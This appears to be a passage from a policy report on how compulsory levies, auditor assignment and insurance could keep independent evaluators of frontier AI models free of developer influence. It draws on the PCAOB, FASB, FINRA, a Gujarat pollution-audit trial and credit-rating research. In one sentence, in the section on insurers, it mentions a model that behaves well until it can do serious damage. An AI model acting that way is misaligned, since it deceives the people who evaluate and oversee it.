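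If an intermediary negotiated goals with developers, the researchers it served would need to be at the same meetings. The FDA consulted patient groups and academics in separate meetings, and by the last two, its agreement with industry was nearly or already complete. Independent researchers were still asking to join the FDA's discussions with industry about drugs on the market. An intermediary would exist to serve such researchers, and their main complaint would probably be about developers who delay or restrict access. The goals could address that by committing each developer to provide access to a new model within a fixed number of days. The deadline would then fall on the companies that pay, and the intermediary could report publicly when they missed it.

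## Who controls the budget when an industry must pay?

The FDA has to renegotiate its fees every five years. Three bodies in American finance collect compulsory charges with no such expiry date. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body, regulates brokerages. Supporters of an AI levy want the same legal right to an income. These three bodies show that the independence it brings depends on who pays, who sets the amount, who appoints the leaders and who can abolish the charge.

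| | PCAOB | FASB | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Listed companies, investment funds and brokerages | Listed companies and investment funds | Member brokerages |
| Who sets the amount | The board, with SEC approval every year | Its parent foundation, with SEC review every year | FINRA's own board, though the SEC can suspend a change |
| Who appoints the leaders | The SEC | The foundation's trustees | Member firms elect some governors, and the board chooses the public ones |
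| Who can abolish the charge | Congress | Congress, and the SEC could stop recognizing FASB's rules | Congress, and the SEC can amend FINRA's rules |

The SEC supervises all three, but it has by far the tightest hold on the PCAOB.

### The accounting support fee

Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to stop. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect audit firms, write auditing standards and discipline firms that break them. The act also let the board collect a yearly accounting support fee.

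According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the companies whose accounts are audited pay most of this charge, and the audit firms do not pay it. A listed company generally pays if its shares were worth more than $75 million on average over the previous year. The threshold is $500 million for an investment fund and, for a brokerage, $5 million in net capital, which is roughly its cash and easily sold assets after debts. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which the board subtracts from its budget before it calculates the support fee.

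An audit firm that resents a harsh inspection therefore cannot respond by paying less. The listed companies also have a stake, because tougher inspections can make their audits more expensive, but a company's fee does not change when inspectors criticize its auditor. An AI levy paid only by frontier developers would lack this separation, since the same few companies would both fund the research and be its subject. If the levy also charged companies that only use AI, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, it would be closer to the PCAOB's arrangement.

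The PCAOB fixes the total first and then divides it by market value. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula, in which a company's share is its average monthly market value in the previous year divided by the sum for all the paying companies and funds. Funds count at only 10% of their value. For 2026, companies and funds owed $280.3 million between them and brokerages owed a further $25.7 million, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. Suppose that the values in the formula added up to $60 trillion, a round number that keeps the sums easy:

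- A company worth $600 billion has a 1% share and owes $2,803,000.
- A company just above the $75 million threshold owes about $350.
- A fund worth $6 billion counts as $600 million and owes $2,803.

At that total, every listed company would pay about half a cent for each $1,000 of its market value. The year before, in 2025, the total for companies and funds was $346.1 million, as Bramwell (2024) reported in *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*. A company with a 1% share would have owed $3,461,000 that year. Its bill then fell by $658,000 only because the board's total fell.

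Dividing the fees by market value put most of the burden on big companies from the start. The board sent its first invoices in August 2003 to about 5,200 listed companies and 3,300 investment companies, to support a budget of $68 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost* (2003). Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reports that just under two-thirds of the recipients owed $1,000 or less, while the 1,000 largest companies owed 87% of the total. Even if the fees covered the whole budget, those 1,000 companies owed an average of only about $59,000 each. A levy on AI developers could use the same formula, but it would have only a handful of payers, with no smaller companies to owe the small bills. Several of the developers are also parts of larger companies whose market value has little to do with AI.

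The board also has an unusually good way to collect, because a company's auditor may not sign an unqualified opinion, the clean report investors expect, while a payment is overdue. Interest of 6% a year starts 30 days after the invoice. The rule has a one-time exception for a company that urgently needs the opinion for an SEC filing, and the board does not enforce the rule for debts under $50. A company that thinks its bill is wrong can petition for a correction within 60 days, and its auditor can keep working in the meantime. New York's AI law similarly bars large developers from operating in the state without paying. An access intermediary has no audit opinion to withhold, so it would depend on the government to make something developers need conditional on payment.

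### The yearly budget

The SEC has to approve both the PCAOB's budget and its fee. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) gives the timeline for the 2026 budget. In March 2025 the board sent the SEC an outline of its plans for 2026, and the SEC replied with guidance. The board then submitted a preliminary budget, which SEC staff reviewed in a series of meetings. The SEC returned its comments in a "passback" letter on 26 November, the board adopted a budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January, three weeks into the year it covered.

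The PCAOB remained subject to federal budget politics despite its compulsory fee, as two details in the order show. Congress let the government's appropriations lapse in October and early November, and the resulting shutdown delayed the passback letter even though appropriations do not fund the board. The White House budget office also applies sequestration, a set of automatic cuts under a 2011 law, to the board. The board had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. It could spend the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025, so the SEC lowered the 2026 fee by the $2.2 million difference.

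The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4%, from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, while the support fee fell by 18.4%, from $374.9 million to $306.0 million. Its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* (2025) noted that spending in 2025 was running about 6%, or roughly $24 million, under budget. That underspending probably explains much of the gap between the two cuts. The board also cut its chair's salary by 52% and its other members' salaries by 42%. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be 12% below the 2025 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

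Thomson Reuters, in *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, linked the PCAOB's 2026 cuts to pressure from the SEC but did not consider them severe, because the SEC had lost 15% of its own staff since early 2025. SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended close supervision of the budget in his *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026). He wrote that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and called the SEC's oversight a crucial check on a board with considerable power over audit firms.

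Atkins has a point about accountability. A body that could set its own compulsory income, with no one able to refuse, would have a power that most government departments lack. But the SEC's yearly approval of the budget lets whoever runs the SEC press for changes in the board's plans. Kalkar and colleagues' fund, which borrows this arrangement, would face the same pressure. A levy rate linked to spending, as in the AI Assessment Fund, would remove the yearly decision, but the income would rise and fall with the industry's investment. Approving a budget for four or five years at a time would keep a public check and make it harder to change the funding in response to a particular study.

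### The attempt to abolish the board

Congress nearly ended the support fee in 2025. On 30 April the House Financial Services Committee approved Representative Huizenga's proposal to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC within a year. The House passed the proposal on 22 May, by 215 votes to 214, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). The transfer would have eliminated the support fee (Ho, *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd Rule*, 2025), saving companies and brokerages hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although the vote does not show that they asked for the change.

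Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of such bills. On 4 June, dozens of former regulators and academics wrote to senators that closing the PCAOB broke this rule. The board's chair, Erica Williams, had argued that its work could not be "cut and pasted" into the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill*. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, decided that the provision violated the Byrd Rule. Keeping it in the bill would then have required 60 votes, which Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd Rule wall in Senate* (2025) described as almost certainly unworkable, and the provision was removed.

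The board therefore survived because of a procedural rule. Its fee had been in law for more than twenty years, which protected it from companies that might have wanted to stop paying, but the House voted by a majority of one to end the arrangement in a tax bill.

If Congress simply taxed AI developers and passed the money to an intermediary, a later majority could probably repeal the tax through reconciliation, because repealing a tax clearly affects federal revenue. That would take only a simple majority in the Senate. The rules on what the intermediary does might survive without the funding. A body with its own duties, staff and legal powers is harder to close through reconciliation, because closing it changes much more than the budget.

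### New leaders under the same fee

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and changes to its auditing standards. Sarbanes-Oxley originally allowed the SEC to dismiss a member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010, as Federal News Network's *What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ruling means to agencies* (2010) reported.

Atkins pushed Williams out in July 2025, weeks after the parliamentarian's decision, according to Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026). The SEC then invited applications for all five seats while other members were still serving. In a speech quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), Mark Koziel, who heads the accountants' professional body, called this a "clear indicator" that those members would be gone by the end of the process.

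On 30 January 2026, the SEC named four new members to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The only existing member it kept was George Botic, the acting chair, who became an ordinary member. Two of the people replaced had terms running to October 2026 and October 2027, according to CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, one of the largest audit firms, with 40 years' experience. As a career auditor, he knows where audits go wrong, but he will also be inspecting the work of former colleagues and competitors. Hagy's *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman* (2026) reports that Hauptman joined the board in August.

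Since then the board has moved towards lighter regulation. It proposed to rescind some of the quality-control rules it adopted in 2024, including one that required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its five-year strategy steers enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm.

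The board completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024 and the fewest since 2021, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The drop came before the new members arrived, and cases can take years to finish, so it is weak evidence about either group of leaders. The quality-control proposal is better evidence of a change in direction, because the board had adopted the rule two years earlier.

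None of this shows that the audit firms captured the board. Atkins had long said that regulators should weigh the burdens they impose, and he appointed people he expected to bring the board "back to basics", as Ho puts it in *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board*. A voter may consider that a normal result of an election. But the audit firms will benefit from the change, and they did not need to withhold money to get it, since they never paid the support fee. The SEC also dismissed a PCAOB chairman under the Biden administration, so this power does not belong to one party.

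### Accounting rules before and after Enron

Until 2002, FASB's parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, funded it through publication sales and donations. The donors included accounting firms and companies that reported their profits under FASB's rules. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced the donations with a support fee, which companies pay alongside the one for the PCAOB. Both fees use the same formula, and the PCAOB collects FASB's fee for the foundation.

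The SEC supervises FASB more loosely than it does the PCAOB. It reviews FASB's fee every year under a separate part of the act (SEC, 2016), and in March 2026 it found the latest fee fair and reasonable, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026). But the foundation's trustees appoint FASB's members, and the SEC cannot replace the board over a disagreement about policy. It could stop recognizing FASB's rules, in which case no one would be obliged to follow them.

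FASB's long dispute over stock options best illustrates what changed. In the 1990s, it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies and senators objected strongly, and FASB settled for having companies disclose the cost in a note. After the compulsory fee arrived, it revived the rule and adopted it, even though the House passed a bill to weaken it. By then, Enron had also made lenient accounting unpopular, and many companies had begun to expense options voluntarily. Still, FASB was in a better position to hold out because it no longer had to ask the objectors for donations.

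More than 140 jurisdictions now require the international board's standards, according to Gadinis. The board's 2001 reform instead put a foundation between the board and its funders, but the foundation still had to raise the money. Enron was one of the companies it approached. David Duncan, who led the audit firm Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, wrote in an e-mail that the company was inclined to give and wanted to know whether a commitment would get it formal or informal access to the standard-setting process. A Senate inquiry made the e-mail public after Enron collapsed.

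The e-mail is evidence of what a donor hoped to buy. It does not show that the trustees offered access or that any accounting rule would have been different, and Enron failed before it could become a lasting supporter. But a donor had still asked about access, despite the board's careful separation from its funders. A compulsory fee makes that question pointless, because the company pays the same amount with or without access. The international foundation cannot tax companies, so it still depends on contributions that countries collect in different ways, along with money from accounting firms and its own publications.

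An access intermediary working across borders would face the same problem. No legislature could charge every frontier developer, but several could each collect a share from developers that sell in their markets and pass it to a common foundation. If one government withdrew, the foundation would lose only part of its income.

### Brokerages and FINRA

Almost every brokerage that deals with the public must join FINRA, so FINRA's member assessments are compulsory in practice. Each firm pays an amount linked to its revenue, a charge for each registered employee and a small charge on sales of securities. FINRA also collects user fees, such as those for licensing exams.

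FINRA's board decides how much to charge. It must file every fee change with the SEC, but the change normally takes effect on filing, and the SEC then has a limited time to suspend it. The PCAOB, by contrast, needs the SEC's approval before it can send an invoice. FINRA has raised its charges in stages during the 2020s. For years before that, it avoided large increases by drawing on its reserves, much of which came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, which its predecessor had owned. The reserves gave FINRA time that the PCAOB doesn't have, because the PCAOB needs approval every year.

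FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a financial incentive to punish. Its published policy is meant to weaken that incentive. It excludes fines from the ordinary operating budget and from decisions about pay, and it requires the board to approve spending them. Congress was stricter with the PCAOB, requiring that its penalties fund scholarships for accounting students. If a legislature let an access intermediary penalize developers for late or restricted access, the scholarship model would suit it better. Otherwise, a developer could claim that the intermediary complained about access in order to fund itself.

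Payers exert influence through the board. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry governors, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe a worry about "composition drift". Public governors may acquire conflicts of interest over time, and the board's attention can move away from the public's priorities even if the number of public seats stays the same. For example, a governor might join as an independent academic and later advise an investment firm. A former executive can also qualify for a public seat after leaving the industry, because the rules focus on current and recent ties.

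A board's gradual drift toward industry would be a larger danger in frontier AI, because many of the people who understand the models well have worked for a developer, consult for one or own shares in one. The majority of independent members that Hassabis has promised could meet the rules at first but be much less independent five years later. An intermediary could ask its board members to report their financial ties every year, and remove anyone whose new ties would have disqualified them at the start. It should also publish votes on contested projects, which would reveal a slow change in who wins them even if each member's disclosures looked harmless.

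The critics Kahn reported find FINRA lenient towards the brokerages that fund it, while some brokerages think it has too much power for a private body that voters cannot remove. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, sued on these grounds, and a federal appeals court stopped the expulsion from taking effect until the SEC could review it. The ruling concerned how much power a private body may use without government review, and it did not settle whether FINRA is generally too harsh or too lenient.

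Both complaints could be accurate if FINRA went easy on the large firms that supply much of its income and was severe with small ones. Researchers could test this by comparing penalties for similar violations at firms of different sizes, much as the 2003 study of the FDA included how much each applicant had paid. Counting unhappy firms would be a poor test, because a strict regulator and an arbitrary one would both have many. FINRA collects from thousands of brokerages, so it can lose any one of them. An AI version would collect from perhaps six companies, so a penalty that drove one away would remove a sixth of its members.

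### After Trump v. Slaughter

The PCAOB's experience shows that a body's leaders can be insecure even when its funding is secure. The Supreme Court made this situation more common in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he gave none of these reasons. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. It held that people who exercise executive power on the president's behalf must be removable at will, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC members. The court relied partly on its 2010 ruling on the PCAOB.

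Gadinis read the ruling as reaching almost every federal agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious. The court ruled only on the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. The court left open whether the president can directly dismiss inferior officers, the officials whom an agency's leaders appoint and supervise.

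Whatever the answer, the president can already control the PCAOB through the SEC. The SEC can dismiss the board's members, and the president can very probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners. He may not have to dismiss anyone, since all three serving commissioners were Republicans in mid-2026 and the PCAOB had already come under new leadership five months before the ruling.

*Slaughter* was not about private boards like those of FASB and FINRA, and the president cannot appoint or dismiss FASB's members. But both organizations need the SEC's approval or recognition, so a commission that follows the president's wishes could obstruct either one. Similarly, a FINRA for AI under the SEC might have a board that is formally independent of the White House, but the SEC could still reject its rules or suspend its fees.

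How the ruling applies to an access intermediary depends partly on what the intermediary does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court treats carrying out a law against private parties as executive power, including writing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court. The court also noted that a body with no executive power need not be subject to the president's removal power. An intermediary that chose research projects and ran secure computers would do none of the listed activities, but one that ordered developers to open their models would clearly exercise executive power. A legislature could therefore have an agency give the orders and a private foundation with its own trustees choose the researchers. It is uncertain whether courts would accept that the foundation had no executive power if it spent a compulsory charge. The US constitution also limits the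 charge itself.

If Congress preferred a federal body, it could still make that body harder to redirect. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, so that a few members cannot act alone, or more than a simple majority. For example, an intermediary's board might need four votes out of five to cancel a project it had already approved. A president could still replace all five members over time. The same rule could also block a sensible cancellation after a security breach, so it would need an emergency exception.

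Secure funding can make a change of leaders more damaging. A charity that drifted from its purpose would lose its donors, but a levy-funded body that did the same would keep its income. This strengthens the case for keeping some philanthropic money outside the fund.

### What the charges did protect

None of the PCAOB's setbacks began with a company refusing to pay. Refusal is impractical because companies need their auditor's signature, and thousands of companies share the cost, so no single payment is large enough to matter. At FASB, the end of voluntary gifts removed the kind of leverage that Enron hoped to gain as a donor. These cases are good evidence for the narrow claim by supporters of an AI levy that developers could not punish an unwelcome finding by stopping a donation. They are less reassuring about a levy with six payers, each of which would have more reason to lobby against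 it.

The charges did not protect the PCAOB from its supervisor or from Congress. Private trustees kept the SEC from choosing FASB's leaders, which suggests that who appoints an intermediary's leaders deserves at least as much attention as the size of its fee. But trustees who choose their own successors can become a closed group. An outside panel with a veto over appointments, like the one for the international accounting board, would limit that risk. For an AI intermediary, the panel could include universities and foreign safety institutes as well as the government that collects the levy.

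Compulsory funding did not stop PCAOB staff from leaking information to a firm the board regulated. In the 2010s KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG and from a current employee who wanted a job there. KPMG could not influence the board's income, but it could offer better-paid work, as AI developers can to almost anyone an intermediary would hire. An intermediary's employees would know which researcher was about to test which weakness, and a developer with that information could quietly fix just that weakness. Limiting each employee to a few projects, as METR does with unreleased models, and delaying moves to a developer would protect against this. These restrictions would also make recruitment more expensive, and the levy would have to cover the difference.

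## Does it matter who chooses and pays the examiner?

Fees fund the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms, but listed companies still choose those firms and pay them directly. Under the White House accord, frontier developers will also choose and directly pay their own auditors. They could instead pay about the same amount into a common fund that chose the examiner. Researchers have tested whether a change like this makes examiners more honest, most directly at factories in India. The evidence from credit-rating agencies covers a longer period but is less clear.

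### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

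*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system produced little reliable information in practice. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator did not trust the reports and reviewed them only cursorily.

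The researchers and the regulator ran a trial with all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average pay per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
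| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus scheme in the second year |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average was still 45,000 rupees, so rewarding accuracy did not increase total pay.

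Near the end of the trial, engineers also re-checked plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher for the auditors than for the engineers.

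The new arrangement reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Several plants under the old arrangement had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of all readings reduced the overall effect to 0.11. The researchers argued against capping the readings because those plants had long records of violations.

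Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because accurate reports mattered most to plants that faced serious penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered a utility cut-off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than one and a half times the limit.

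### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, and how closely anyone checked the audits, all at once. With 473 plants, they could not test each change separately, so the trial doesn't show whether random assignment alone would have worked or how much the central pool contributed.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some re-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for any measurements.

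The bonus is the only part with some separate evidence, because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new arrangement had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the other plants showed no jump. The researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have changed that year. Auditors had also reported more pollution under the new arrangement in the first year, before the bonus.

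The trial also did not test a levy, since the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the plants under the new arrangement paid neither the pool nor their auditors. If a compulsory charge on all the plants had funded the pool, auditors would have had the same reasons to be honest, because no single plant could have hired, dismissed or paid them. But the plants could have lobbied together over the size of the pool or who ran it. Two years may also be too short to expose other weaknesses. The researchers warned that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

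### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors want accurate ratings, while companies that sell bonds, called issuers, want high ratings so they can offer lower interest. The agencies originally charged investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In the years between, researchers could compare ratings from an agency that charged issuers with ratings from one that still charged investors.

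*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, enough to reduce an issuer's interest costs by roughly $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

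S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. But the study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults, so although S&P clearly became more generous, it could have been too strict before.

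*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found similar behaviour in recent decades by studying loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Walt Disney took out such a loan for up to $2.25 billion in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Differences like this let the researchers compare cheap and expensive downgrades for the same company over time.

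A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade made a credit rating agency about 26% less likely to issue one in a given quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It held even when a fall in commodity prices had made some borrowers' problems obvious, so it can't easily be explained by borrowers hiding bad news. The pattern did not weaken after S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and promised to improve.

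A rating agency typically charges a large fee when it first rates a bond and a fixed annual fee afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's ban on result-dependent pay would allow fees like these, so the agencies' record supports the concern that auditors would still be lenient in order to be rehired.

### Competition between agencies

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to raise standards. Studies disagree on whether it did so for credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency that also charged issuers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because its share grew faster in some industries than others, they could compare changes in S&P's and Moody's ratings across industries.

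Where Fitch's share rose by about 14 percentage points, those ratings rose by the equivalent of one company in five moving up one step, such as from A- to A. S&P's ratings also became less useful for predicting defaults. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with weak ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with strong ones, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was high.

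*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found that the link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings disappeared after controlling for hidden differences between industries that might have affected both. This weakens the claim that competition inflated ratings, though it does not directly address the loss of predictive power. Becker and Milbourn also cite research on ratings of insurance companies, where the arrival of a second agency improved the ratings. Competition between AI verifiers may not lower standards, but this research gives little reason to expect that it would reliably raise them.

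### When investors pay

Some smaller agencies still charge investors. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's was slower to identify companies at risk of default than Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, and less accurate at ranking credit risk. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. Compared with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, S&P was stricter and more accurate, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

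These comparisons mix the effect of payment with other differences between agencies, such as staff and information. Information may matter a great deal. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies use an issuer's confidential information only if the issuer pays them. An AI developer might similarly tell more to an auditor it hired than to an evaluator someone else assigned. A common fund would therefore need a rule giving assigned evaluators the same access as hired ones.

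Investors also have interests of their own. Egan-Jones told the SEC that it did not know whether its clients stood to gain or lose from particular securities, although some of its staff did. The SEC sanctioned the agency in 2013. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which business students playing analysts gave a company a higher rating when an important client would profit from its success, and a lower one when the client was betting against it. The bias was smaller when the company had sophisticated investors, who might notice a distorted rating.

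Investor-paid agencies may be more useful as a check on other agencies than as a replacement for them. Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it, apparently because S&P had become more concerned about its reputation. An access intermediary could have a similar effect on auditors that developers hire. An auditor would have more reason to be careful if independent researchers might soon study the same model and publish their findings.

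Becker and Milbourn note that credit rating agencies stopped relying mainly on investors' fees in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easier to use a rating without paying for it. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which this free-riding helps keep investor-paid agencies from taking over the market, even though their ratings are more accurate. An intermediary's published research would be just as easy to use without paying, so voluntary subscriptions would probably not support it. In the model, society also pays for two agencies to study the same borrower. Duplicate checks on AI models would need to catch enough errors to justify their cost.

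### Insurers that pay when they are wrong

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers who choose and pay licensed verifiers will look for lenient ones, and that a government too inexperienced to regulate AI directly would struggle to notice. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the examiner would lose money by misjudging risk. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay the resulting claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the client to a competitor.

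The insurer could hire the same specialists that a verifier would, monitor the developer throughout the policy and refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge the safety of individual models.

Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Electricity was new, and the insurers lost money when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the laboratory's tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand a safe one. He argues that AI is different because a model that attacks another company's computers may not harm its own developer or customers.

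He also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund the institute because they pay for accidents. This funding is closer to the Gujarat arrangement because carmakers do not pay for the ratings. Under Weil's plan for AI, the developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium, so the safeguard would be that the insurer could lose money.

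Weil admits that this safeguard fails for the most extreme risks, because an insurer cannot lose more money than it has. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion covers a developer that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage:

- Expected damage to society: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year
- Expected loss to the insurer: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

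The insurer would have a financial reason to care about only 1% of the expected damage, and would set its premium accordingly. Weil accepts that, for these risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Public officials would monitor the dangers that premiums did not cover. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as US nuclear operators do after an accident.

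He argues that the same precautions, such as stronger containment during testing, reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. That is plausible for a security breach like the one at Hugging Face, but less so for a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage. He also relies on historical examples and has no trial like the one in Gujarat to show that insurers assess risks more accurately than auditors do. The incentive would also be weak for harms that rarely lead to successful lawsuits, because insurers would seldom have to pay for them.

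Insurers could still help an access intermediary by refusing to cover developers that do not admit its evaluators, which would give it leverage that METR lacks. They could also jointly fund safety tests, as they do for cars. But they would have little reason to pay for some research, such as studies of how a model affects its users' political views, so the intermediary should fund that work from other sources. Insurers might also want to see unfavourable results before their competitors did, so the intermediary should publish findings to everyone at once.

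### Assigning people to models

An intermediary could apply the Gujarat arrangement most directly to standard tests, such as those that check whether a model helps users make biological weapons. It would keep a list of evaluators with the necessary skills and security, and choose among them by lottery. The AI Assessment Fund would already choose and pay evaluators in place of developers, and a lottery would also keep the fund's staff from favouring particular ones.

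Frontier AI has fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had auditors, so the lottery might sometimes include only two or three. A developer could then guess which evaluator it would get, but it still couldn't reward a lenient one with the next job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where examiners need time to learn a client's systems. Two or three years might suit AI, with staggered end dates so that a developer's evaluators didn't all change at once.

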